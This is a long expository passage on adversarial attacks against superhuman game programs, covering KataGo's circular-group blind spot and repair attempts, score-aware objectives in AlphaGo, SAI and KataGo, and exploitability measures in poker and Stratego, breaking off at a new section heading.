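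If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, Go has a value of 0 when each side plays Black equally often. An adversary that wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits scores 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946 on average. KataGo's exploitability at that setting is therefore at least 0.946, out of a possible maximum of 1.

More search reduced KataGo's losses, but slowly. The adversary won 82% of 50 games against KataGo at one million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. With so few games, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer, so more search is not a practical defence.

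Search does so little because the value network's estimates are wrong in these positions. For most of a lost game, the network put KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. A line of play that leads to a capture many moves later therefore looks safe until the search reaches that capture.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it without computer help. *Human games* records that Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games on the online server KGS. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a professional beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

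Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are separate superhuman programs trained in the same general way as KataGo. The adversary had never played either, and its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF. These rates are low, but far too high for a player that loses to a weak amateur on the team. In a discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay from early 2023, that team member calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world number one would rank among the top 250 in the world.

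Some readers of the essay doubted that this counts as humans beating KataGo, because the attack came from a training run with a large budget and unlimited access to KataGo's network. Someone who could play millions of practice games against a simulated Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, might find a weakness in his play too, and who deserved credit for the win would be debatable. The objection is fair about how hard the attack was to discover, but Pelrine needed only game records to learn it, and the KGS bot had no connection with the team. A frozen program will also repeat the same mistake in every game, while a human champion would presumably learn from the first loss.

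### A cycle that includes a superhuman player

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to an Elo lead of about 620 points. A rating based only on those games would therefore place the adversary far above every human, while a rating based on its games against amateurs would place it below them.

Czarnecki and colleagues argued that strategies in games like Go form fewer cycles as they get stronger. Wang and colleagues took this to imply that results involving a player as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive, and present their adversary as evidence against that.

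KataGo still beats nearly every opponent that was trained to play Go well, so ratings do predict most of its results. The adversary's strategy is very weak in general but beats KataGo, and finding it took a search aimed specifically at that program. For anyone relying on KataGo, though, this exception matters more than its usual results, because an attacker can use the same strategy in every game.

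Further training changed KataGo's weaknesses but did not steadily remove them. The adversary that beat the newest KataGo also beat a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but it did poorly against a still earlier, much weaker version. An attack that worked on that early version did not work well on the later ones.

### Training on circular positions

Wu began the first repair in December 2022. From then on, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions in which a circular attack was already under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a May 2023 KataGo network that used 32 visits per move, and about 6% of games against the same network without search.

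Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, this time against the repaired networks. It won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still attacked rings, but in a slightly different way.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues followed this repair through two more versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). By then Wu had added positions found by online players, and a few tenths of a percent of self-play games started with rings on the board. The December 2023 network had more than twice as much of this training as the May one. A new circular adversary still beat the December network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, in 27% at 65,536.

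In February 2024 Wu added positions from that attack as well. The next adversary used a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues report that retraining the original adversary raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the computing used for the defence. The added positions made KataGo harder to attack, but it still had not learned to judge rings in general.

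They also found a "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings. It beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the roughly 64 visits that network needs to be superhuman. Training the adversary took 6% as much computing as training KataGo. In the attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently to capture one back. But the superko rule forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. As *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains, this lets the adversary secure a key point and bring a dead group back to life.

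The mistake is strange because KataGo had trained with superko, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. Perhaps superko so seldom affects the best move that the network learned to ignore it. More search fixes this error more easily than it fixes the circular one.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In the second repair, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo to resist the original adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary, and the rest were self-play to preserve its skill at normal Go. The share of games against the adversary was far larger than in Wu's repair because Tseng's team was willing to give up some ordinary playing strength.

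In each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, although it seldom reached 100%. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds.

But the last adversary won 90% of its games against the final KataGo, and still won 42% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Its training took 26% as much compute as KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that had played no part in the nine rounds. It too learned to attack rings, and it won 81% of games against KataGo at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of KataGo's compute.

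The separate attack was much less effective against deeper search, winning only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. This suggests that the arms race made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply. When KataGo searched little, though, the separate attack took less compute to find than the original. It passed a 60% win rate at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days.

All nine rounds produced circular attacks, which differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. Human players find these differences minor, and a person who can defend against one attack can defend against the others with about the same effort. KataGo had to learn to defend against them one at a time. Finding each new attack took far more computing than learning to stop it, and over the nine rounds the attacking side used 18 times as much as the defending side.

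Tseng and colleagues see some hope because stopping a known attack takes little compute, so a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the dangerous cases. They suggest finding attacks faster or getting the network to generalise from fewer of them. Neither would be easy, given that nine rounds were not enough for one family of attacks.

### A different kind of network

All the programs known to be vulnerable used convolutional networks, or very probably did. A convolutional layer updates each point on the board using only nearby points, so information needs many layers to cross the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a program around a vision transformer, a network in which a single layer can update each part of the board using information from every other part.

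The researchers trained this program from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. At 32,768 visits per move, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals, but it also lost to circular attacks. After retraining against the program, the adversary won 78% of games when the program used 65,536 visits per move. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits.

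Tseng and colleagues judged their defences by three standards. The program should not make losing mistakes that a human would avoid, training an adversary that beats it should take a lot of compute, and extra search should correct its remaining errors. All three defences increased the compute needed for an attack, and extra search helped to varying degrees. With each defence, however, the program still made losing mistakes that a human would avoid, and an expert could carry out several of the attacks by hand.

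### What causes the blind spot

Wu's explanation, given in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, is that the network learned a shortcut for counting liberties. In a row of three stones in open space, the first stone has three liberties, the second adds two to make five, and the third adds three, for a correct total of eight. A convolutional network can easily learn to pass a running total from stone to stone like this.

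In a ring, the count comes back to the stone where it began. Unless the network tracks which stones it has already counted, it adds the same liberties again. The ring then seems to have more liberties than it has, which would explain why KataGo does not defend it. Tracking the stones takes a more complicated method, and training does little to favor one if rings seldom matter. Wu guessed that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. He was more than 70% confident that the network's local design and the shortage of examples together were the main cause.

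There is good evidence that the ring itself causes KataGo's misjudgments. Wu took positions that KataGo misjudged and edited them so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a closed loop but the group inside stayed trapped. KataGo then judged them correctly. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. Clear differences appeared at layer 26, in only a few channels. Training on circular positions changed activity in those same channels.

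Wu later described a second shortcut that fails when a group forms a ring. An eye is usually false, meaning it will not keep the group alive, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. But a group that forms a ring can live with two eyes that both look false, a shape called the two-headed dragon. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says this also fools people at first, but they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

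The transformer experiment is evidence against the idea that convolutional networks cause the flaw. A transformer does not need to pass liberty counts from neighbour to neighbour, yet it made the same kind of mistake. Wu had said beforehand that he did not know whether a transformer would do better. The design may still affect how severe the flaw is. Tseng and colleagues cite a network combining both designs that was more robust than a similar convolutional one, though still vulnerable. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the flaw.

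The rarity of circular positions fits the broader pattern of networks making more errors in positions they seldom see. It also explains why adding a small number of these positions changed KataGo's judgement so quickly. But rarity cannot fully explain the weakness, because KataGo still failed after nine rounds in which almost a fifth of its games were against adversaries that attacked rings. Wu argues that there are too many kinds of ring. The ring and the groups around it can have different numbers of liberties and eyes of different sizes, and three or four groups may be fighting at once. The network learns the combinations it sees without learning the general principle.

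Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness. An agent may explore little beyond its usual play if its only opponent matches it in strength and judges positions the same way. If both copies misjudge a ring as safe, neither will try to capture it, and the game will not reveal the mistake. This would also help to explain why vulnerable rings are so rare in training. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not test it directly. A direct test would require training a comparable Go program against a varied set of opponents and then attacking it.

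Forgetting is a less likely cause. A commenter on the essay imagined KataGo learning to avoid rings in one corner, losing to rings in another, and eventually forgetting the first lesson. But in the nine-round experiment, later versions of KataGo still beat earlier adversaries. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which kept games from all previous rounds. The new adversaries won by finding variations that KataGo had not seen.

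### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

In an interview published in March 2026, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples of them. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved and expects that some unusual combination with a large enough ring will still defeat the network. He may have given the interview well before it was published, since the host describes the attack research as a year or two old.

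Work on these errors continued through 2025. The people who run KataGo list specially trained versions on its *Extra Networks* page, with warnings about some of them. One strong network from late 2024 may lack the latest corrections for blind spots. A very small network posted in April 2025 has too few layers to take in the whole board, and may be unusually weak in fights between very large groups. Another, from September 2025, seems to have been optimised for beating superhuman opponents and might play badly when it is behind or in unfamiliar positions. The page gives no measured error rates, but the warnings show that a stronger network does not always have fewer blind spots.

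The main training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026. KataGo's website describes them as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier models. The new design alone is unlikely to have removed the weakness, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer had it too. But the new networks are much stronger than that one and were trained on years of accumulated data that includes circular positions, so they may well be harder to attack.

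Their ratings and their results against people can't settle this. The site calculates its ratings from games between KataGo networks, which may all misjudge the same positions. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had a two-stone head start and won the deciding game by playing for territory. A direct test would be to freeze one of the new networks and train a fresh adversary against it, giving KataGo as much search as people use in practice.

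## Go programs that ignore the margin of victory

KataGo loses to ring attacks because it misjudges the position. A Go program can also give up points needlessly in positions it judges correctly, if its reward ignores the margin of victory. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, learned first from human games and then from self-play, where a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty. David Wu later included the score in KataGo's objective, which rewarded the program for keeping its points but may also have made it less likely to gamble when losing.

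### Giving up points when ahead

White moves second in Go and receives compensation called komi, usually 7.5 points. The extra half point prevents ties and makes the narrowest possible win half a point. DeepMind's *Day 1* (2017) reports that AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by that margin in May 2017. According to Engadget, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis explained afterwards that AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning rather than its margin. The half-point result is therefore weak evidence that the game was close.

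Suppose such a program leads by fifteen points and one fight is still undecided. A defensive move gives up six points but removes almost all the risk. A program rewarded only for winning will play it, because a nine-point lead is enough. Irpan (2016) calls this consolidation and contrasts it with a real misplay, where the search has overlooked that a move lowers the chance of winning. If the program goes on to win, Irpan advises suspecting consolidation. A third possibility is that the program loses points and gains nothing, which can happen when several moves all win with near certainty and it has no reason to prefer the one that keeps more points.

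In May 2019, the developers of the Go program SAI arranged games on the small 9 by 9 board against Oh Chimin, a Korean 7-dan amateur. SAI won the first three games with a setting that counted only wins. *SAI* (2019) reports that, by the program's own evaluations, it was playing inferior moves from move 20 onwards. In later games SAI gave Oh up to six extra points and still won. It could evidently have won the first three games by more, although these were only a few games against one player.

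SAI's network estimates the chance of winning at every possible komi, using a curve with two parameters, so the program can distinguish a narrow lead from a wide one. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* describes a setting, λ, that controls how this information affects play. At λ = 0 the program plays only to win, and above 0 it also plays for a larger margin.

Giving up points is harmless if only the result matters and the program estimates its winning chances correctly. If the estimate is wrong, a larger lead gives the program a margin for error. Slack moves also set a bad example for people who study with the program, and a program that starts a game far behind needs every point.

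### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

Lee had lost the first three games. At move 78 of the fourth, he played a wedge in the centre, and AlphaGo answered badly at move 79. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying that the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning was about 70% at that point and fell sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo then played a run of very poor moves and resigned after move 180.

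AlphaGo's value network misjudged the position at move 79, which would have been a mistake under any scoring system, so the reward does not explain that move. The reward matters more for the moves after 87, when AlphaGo estimated that it was losing. A human player who is slightly behind often keeps the score close and waits for an error. AlphaGo had no incentive to keep the score close, because losing by one point was as bad as losing by fifty. It could only try to improve its small estimated chance of winning.

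That estimate depends on how the search models the opponent's replies. Suppose a threat fails against one reply and works against every other. If the simulated opponent finds the right reply 60% of the time, the search gives the threat a 40% chance of success. A professional will find it practically every time, and the exchange may leave the program worse off. Mile Gu, a professor at Nanyang Technological University whom 9to5Google quoted after the game, explained that when AlphaGo is losing, it is pushed towards moves that turn the game around unless the opponent answers at exactly the right point.

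The 2016 program combined its value network with fast simulated games played to the end. SmartGo's *Wishful thinking*, by the maker of another Go program, points out that the value network could identify such an exchange as harmful. But AlphaGo had no way to determine that the network should overrule the simulations in this case. The bad moves therefore probably came from both the reward and a poor model of the opponent. With an accurate model of Lee, a win-only program would still have taken risks, but would have chosen ones he might fail to handle.

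SmartGo's remedy is to adjust its internal komi until it appears to have a good chance of winning. If it is five points behind, for instance, it plays as though it had been given those points. It then makes sensible moves that would lose by a little, and it may recover if the opponent makes a mistake. This method also improves its play in handicap games. SmartGo's author thought the method would work poorly for AlphaGo, whose value network had learned which side was ahead but not by how many points.

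### How KataGo counts the score

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes two changes in KataGo that involve the score. First, the network learns to predict the final margin and the owner of each point, as well as the winner. The ownership of each point shows which part of the board the network misjudged, which a loss alone does not reveal. In a comparison run without these predictions, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength.

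The second change concerns what KataGo tries to achieve. Its search maximises the average of

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here x is the final margin in points, sign(x) is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and b is the width of the board, normally 19. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the margin its network predicts. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that.

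The arctangent flattens far from the expected margin. With c = 0.4, the first twenty points above x₀ add about 0.21 to the total, while the next twenty add only 0.08. Wu chose this shape to encourage likely gains near the expected score without making the program pursue large, improbable ones. The score part can vary by at most 0.8, whereas the difference between winning and losing is 2, so KataGo always rates a certain win above a certain loss.

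To see the effect, suppose KataGo expects to win by ten points and has two candidate moves. A safe move wins 92% of the time, by half a point. An ambitious one wins 88% of the time, by twenty points. When either move fails, KataGo loses by half a point. (The real program works with a spread of possible margins.)

| | Safe move | Ambitious move |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 92% | 88% |
| Margin when it wins | 0.5 points | 20 points |
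| Average of the win term alone | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Average of the score term | −0.12 | +0.09 |
| KataGo's total | 0.72 | 0.85 |

The win term for the safe move is 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84, so AlphaGo's objective favours it. The score term for a half-point win, which is 9.5 points below the expected margin, is 0.4 × (2/π) × arctan(−9.5/19), or about −0.12. A twenty-point win gives +0.12 and a half-point loss −0.13. Weighting these by their probabilities gives the figures in the table, and KataGo picks the ambitious move. It would keep picking that move until the move's chance of winning fell to about 82%, so in this example it would give up almost ten percentage points of winning chances for a bigger margin.

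Wu's comparison runs did not test the score term in the objective separately, so they do not show whether it makes KataGo stronger or weaker. He said he added it to make the program more useful for analysing human games and better at handicap games.

### Catching up against a weaker player

The score term gives KataGo a reason to keep the margin small when it is losing, which AlphaGo did not have. But it also makes gambling for a win less attractive. Suppose KataGo expects to lose by ten points. A quiet move wins 5% of the time and otherwise loses by ten, while a gamble wins 8% of the time and otherwise loses by forty. All wins are by half a point. Under the win-only objective, the quiet move is worth −0.90 and the gamble −0.84, so KataGo would gamble. Under Wu's formula, they are worth about −0.89 and −1.07, so KataGo plays the quiet move even though it wins less often.

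Another difficulty is that self-play teaches a program its winning chances against an equally strong opponent. Suppose a trap would catch a human professional one time in five but would never catch KataGo. Ordinary self-play teaches the network that the trap is worthless. But a player who gives handicap stones, which the weaker side places on the board before the game begins, needs the opponent to make this kind of mistake in order to win. Poker programs have a related problem when they play to be hard to exploit but fail to exploit weak opponents.

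KataGo's early training included handicap positions but offered little practice at overcoming a handicap. In 5% of games, Black received free extra moves, up to three on a full-sized board. In 90% of those games, Wu adjusted the komi to compensate White. White therefore faced extra stones without compensation in only about 0.5% of all games, and against an equally strong opponent.

Wu later added training that addresses this more directly. *KataGo new run*, which he posted under the name lightvector, describes a small share of games in which one side searches up to eight times as much as the other but starts at a disadvantage. The network's input includes which side it is playing. The stronger side learns to create complications, and the weaker side learns to play solidly. In high-handicap games, KataGo stopped opening with invasions of all four corners, perhaps because these settle the position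 too early and make the game easier for the opponent.

So KataGo has had some practice at setting problems for a weaker player, but that player is KataGo itself with less time to search, and its mistakes may not resemble a person's. In March 2020, Wu called the program's handling of caution and aggression in handicap games "still pretty basic" (lightvector, 2020, *KataGo*). Wu has also said that strong human players are probably better than KataGo at giving very large handicaps, and that anyone building a program for this should start by modelling human play.

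### Shin Jin-seo's two-stone match

Shin Jin-seo played his three games against KataGo on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026. His two extra stones were worth about 18 points, and computer evaluations put his initial chance of winning at 99%. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

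KataGo won the first game. Its second move was an unusual approach to a corner. Shin thought the move might have lost a point, but it made his month of preparation useless, as he told Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Shin held his lead into the middle game, then tried to split two white groups at move 103 and fell behind for the first time. KataGo then captured five stones in the lower right. When Shin resigned after 245 moves, KataGo was an estimated 28.8 points ahead, a swing of about 47 points from the start.

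Shin began the second game with a long, memorised sequence that settled a quarter of the board within 53 moves and left KataGo less room to complicate the game. IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that his estimated winning chance fell to 89% during a fight in the centre. He had planned to avoid fighting but cut KataGo's central group in two at move 102, and Korea JoongAng Daily credits that cut with securing his advantage. He won by 4.5 points. In the third game his estimated chance never fell below 95%, and he won by 11.5 points.

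Afterwards Shin told reporters that the program's weakness seemed to be that it was too perfect. "Even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks," he said, according to The Korea Times. Either the score term or training against equals could produce this behaviour. The margins also fit his description, because KataGo recovered about 14 of the 18.5 points in the second game and 7 in the third, and failed gambles would often have made its losses larger.

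The first game is evidence against calling this a weakness. KataGo overcame the whole handicap without an obviously desperate gamble, because steady pressure eventually led one of the best human players into errors. It also played aggressively in the second game, which Shin said briefly made him think he might lose. Its reputation may also help. According to Yangcheng Evening News, human opponents tend to avoid fighting KataGo because they assume it has already worked out any fight it starts. Riskier play might have won the third game, but it might also have given Shin easier wins in the others.

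Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Before the match, he put his chance of winning at about 10%, according to Chosun Online. If he meant 10% for each game, that estimate implies less than a 3% chance of winning at least two of three, so it was probably too low. But three games are too few to show that he is KataGo's equal at this handicap. A player with a 30% chance in each game would still win at least two of three about one time in five.

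## Poker and Stratego: training to be hard to exploit

KataGo's developer trained it to be strong, and other researchers later found how exploitable it was. In poker and in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, researchers usually aim for low exploitability from the start, because a predictable player gives hidden information away. If someone bets only with strong cards, opponents learn to fold. A good player has to randomize their actions, and an equilibrium strategy does so in proportions that no opponent can profit from, even one who knows them. This guarantee holds in two-player zero-sum games but not in games with more players, such as Diplomacy.

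### Learning from regret

Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) in 2007. With CFR, an agent responds to all the rounds it has played, which keeps it from adapting only to its own last strategy. An action's regret is how much more the agent would have earned so far by always choosing that action. In each new round, the agent chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probability proportional to their regret.

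Suppose two copies of an agent both start with the earlier mixture of 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors. The regrets are −0.1 for rock, 0.3 for paper and −0.2 for scissors, so both copies play paper in the second round. Scissors would have won that round and rock would have lost it, which brings the total regrets to −1.1 for rock, 0.3 for paper and 0.8 for scissors. CFR now plays scissors 73% of the time and paper 27%, because the totals still include the first round. An agent that responded only to the last round would switch entirely to scissors.

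The strategy keeps changing from round to round, but its average over all rounds approaches one third for each choice. In any two-player zero-sum game, if neither player's regret exceeds ε per round, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching from their average strategy.

In poker, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) keeps separate regrets for each information set, which is everything a player can see at one point in the game, such as their own cards and the bets so far. It weights each result by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to that point if the agent played to reach it. The agent therefore also learns about situations that its current strategy avoids, which AlphaZero-style self-play may neglect.

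Keeping a table of regrets is impractical for Stratego because a player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands for a Texas hold'em player. A neural network can replace the table, but developers normally keep only the latest network, and CFR's guarantee applies to the average strategy over training, not to the latest one.

### Staying close to a reference policy

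Regularised self-play makes the latest policy itself settle down. It subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from a reference policy. With a common form of the penalty, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

ρ · e^(q/λ)

where ρ is the action's probability under the reference, q is its average reward and λ is the weight of the penalty.

With λ = 1 and a reference that plays each option a third of the time, the best response to the same rock-paper-scissors player is 44% paper instead of 100%. The best response to that is 38% scissors, and the next is 35% scissors. Each response is closer than the last to playing every option a third of the time, so the responses spiral into the equilibrium instead of circling.

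Rock-paper-scissors is a convenient case because the reference is already the equilibrium. In most games, a fixed reference pulls the agent somewhat away from equilibrium. Two solutions are to reduce λ during training or to update the reference. DeepNash, the Stratego program that DeepMind announced in 2022, updates it. The program trains with one reference until its policy settles, makes that policy the new reference, and repeats.

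*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) uses the running average of the agent's past policies as the reference. After 5,000 steps of rock-paper-scissors, this method's exploitability, the sum of what a best response could gain against each side, was 0.0003. Plain self-play's was 1.999 out of a possible 2, so it was almost completely predictable at any given moment.

### Measuring exploitability in poker

Kuhn poker is small enough for an exact calculation. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card, and either can then bet one more chip.

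Suppose the second player plays perfectly, except that they always fold a queen when facing a bet instead of calling one time in three. A first player with the jack now does better by bluffing. The bluff wins one chip if the opponent has the queen and loses two if the opponent has the king, for an average of −0.5. Against perfect play, the first player loses one chip on average with the jack, whether they bluff or not. The mistake therefore costs the second player half a chip whenever the first player holds the jack, which is one deal in three. The first player gains nothing from it with any other card, so the exploitability is exactly 1/6 of a chip per hand.

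A computer finds this figure by freezing the agent's strategy and working backwards through every possible deal and sequence of bets, choosing the opponent's best action at each information set. No-limit Texas hold'em is too large for this. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2017) introduced a test called local best response, which needs less computation. It tracks how likely the agent is to hold each possible hand, given the agent's bets so far, then picks the action that would earn the most if neither player bet again.

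For example, suppose the pot is 10 chips and the tester has a 30% chance of winning if both players check to the end. Checking is worth 3 chips. Suppose that the program folds to a bet of 10 chips 60% of the time, and that the tester beats the hands that call only 20% of the time. A bet is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4 chips

so the tester bets. A real best response would also plan its later bets, so this method gives only a lower bound on exploitability. It also requires access to the program's probabilities, which an ordinary opponent would not have.

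Lisý and Bowling found that the leading programs were very far from equilibrium. Act1 and Slumbot had tied when they played each other, but the local best response procedure separated them. According to *DeepStack*, it won more than 3 big blinds per hand from each, while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. These programs had solved a simplified version of poker that treats similar hands and bet sizes as identical, so a strategy close to equilibrium in that version could still be highly exploitable in the real game.

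The same test lost money against DeepStack, which recalculates its strategy during play. This is good evidence that DeepStack lacked the other programs' large weaknesses, but the test looks only one action ahead, so it could have missed subtler ones.

### When plain self-play is harder to exploit

Savcı compared four kinds of training on board games by freezing each agent and training a new opponent to beat it. The table gives the new opponent's average win rate over eight runs, so a lower rate means the agent was harder to exploit.

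| Game | Plain self-play | Fixed reference | Periodic snapshot | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 76% | 44% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 92% | 67% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 87% | 52% | 43% |
| Hex | 93% | 96% | 89% | 92% |

Moving references helped a great deal in Connect Four and Othello. But in Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess played on a 3 by 4 board, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit. It also won 59% of its games against the running-average agent and lost 40%. Savcı attributes this to the absence of cycles. The new opponent's win rate against the plain agent fell steadily during training, from 52% to 28%, whereas in Connect Four it stayed high. If training does not cycle between strategies, a penalty for changing strategy only slows improvement. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single game of this kind. Hex was too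 hard for all four methods, so its results provide little evidence either way.

A moving reference can also fall too far behind and pull the agent back toward an outdated strategy. A snapshot replaced every 200 updates is 100 updates old on average but almost 200 just before it is replaced, while a running average can have a constant lag of 100. With these settings in the Coin Game, in which two players compete for coins on a grid, 10 of 40 snapshot runs ended with an agent that a new opponent could beat, compared with none of the 40 running-average runs. Across all the settings tested, 32% of snapshot runs and 25% of running-average runs failed this way, a difference that could be due to chance. The running average is therefore a safer default, but a snapshot replaced more often can work as well.

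### Ataraxos and the hidden pieces of Stratego

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. When two pieces meet, both players see their ranks, and the weaker piece usually leaves the board. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) puts the number of possible game states at 10^535, compared with 10^164 for a version of Texas hold'em.

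DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon, and DeepMind (2022) reported that it ranked among the top three players there. But most strong players had left the site by then, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). DeepNash's opponents also did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including one to Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion.

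Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them, and both learn by self-play from a random start. A penalty keeps the moves close to random play at first, then weakens during training as the network updates become smaller. They found that weakening the penalty too quickly produced fast early gains but left the program too predictable and often easy to exploit. When they compared 22 versions from the training run, later ones generally beat earlier ones, with no sign of large cycles.

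A third network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. In self-play the true answer is available, so the network can train on it directly. Before each move, Ataraxos uses this network to generate possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, then plays out 1,000 continuations of 40 moves each. It gives each legal move a probability proportional to

(e^q · ρ^0.002 · π^0.02)^(1/0.022)

where q is the move's estimated value between −1 and 1, ρ is its probability under random play and π is its probability under the move network. If two moves are otherwise equal, an advantage of 0.02 in q makes one about 2.5 times as likely as the other. Without the π term, it would be about 22,000 times as likely, and the program would almost always play whatever the search preferred.

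That term matters because the search assumes that the opponent plays like Ataraxos. Search with the term raised the program's Elo rating to 2218, from 2095 without search. Search without the term lowered it to 1733. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search had overfitted to quirks of the move network that other opponents do not share. The network that guesses hidden pieces has the same limitation because it learned from Ataraxos's own arrangements, which differ from human ones. The researchers randomly switched off parts of this network during training to help it handle unfamiliar opponents.

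Ataraxos played Niemeijer in July 2025, and the work appeared in the 1 October 2026 issue of *Nature*, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*. The program won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

The match was a better test of exploitability than most matches because Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned $100 for every win. In Barrage, a version with eight pieces per side, he played 50 games against Ataraxos without search, winning 21 and losing 26, with three draws. He then played 50 more against the version with search. He was already familiar with how it arranged its pieces, but he won only 14 games and lost 31.

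Still, a trained adversary can play millions of games, far more than the few dozen a person can try. KataGo also beat strong human players before an adversary exposed its weakness. Sokota and colleagues don't report training an adversary against Ataraxos or measuring its exploitability, and press coverage mentions no attempt by anyone else. Ataraxos might be harder to attack than KataGo because it chooses its arrangements and moves at random, so an opponent can't simply replay a winning game. But an adversary could exploit a consistent bias in those choices. The code is public and training is cheap, so other researchers could train an adversary to check.

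### Winning more from weak opponents

Low exploitability limits how much an agent can lose, but does not ensure that it wins much from a bad player. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot et al., 2023) measures both how much an agent wins and how much it can lose. Each agent plays 1,000-round matches against 43 programs from past tournaments, some deliberately weak. Its score is its average winnings minus the most that any one program wins from it.

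An agent that plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each scores about 0, even against a program that always plays rock. An opponent that noticed the pattern could win up to 1,000 points from that program. To profit, an agent has to take a risk. If it plays paper 60% of the time and the other options 20% each, it gains 0.4 points per round against constant rock but loses 0.4 per round if the opponent switches to scissors.

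Lanctot and colleagues found that several learning methods, including one based on a language model, could exploit many of the programs but lost to the best ones. Those programs look for patterns in an opponent's play while making their own hard to predict. The benchmark measures exploitability only against its 43 programs, so an adversary trained against a particular agent might win more.

Rock-paper-scissors exaggerates the problem, because an equilibrium player gains nothing from an opponent's mistakes. In Stratego, bad moves lose pieces against any opponent, and Ataraxos won at least 97 of 100 games against each of five older programs. Poker is in between. In Timbers and colleagues' Leduc poker experiment, the near-equilibrium strategy beat a very weak agent, but by much less than it could have.

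### Removing some of the agent's actions

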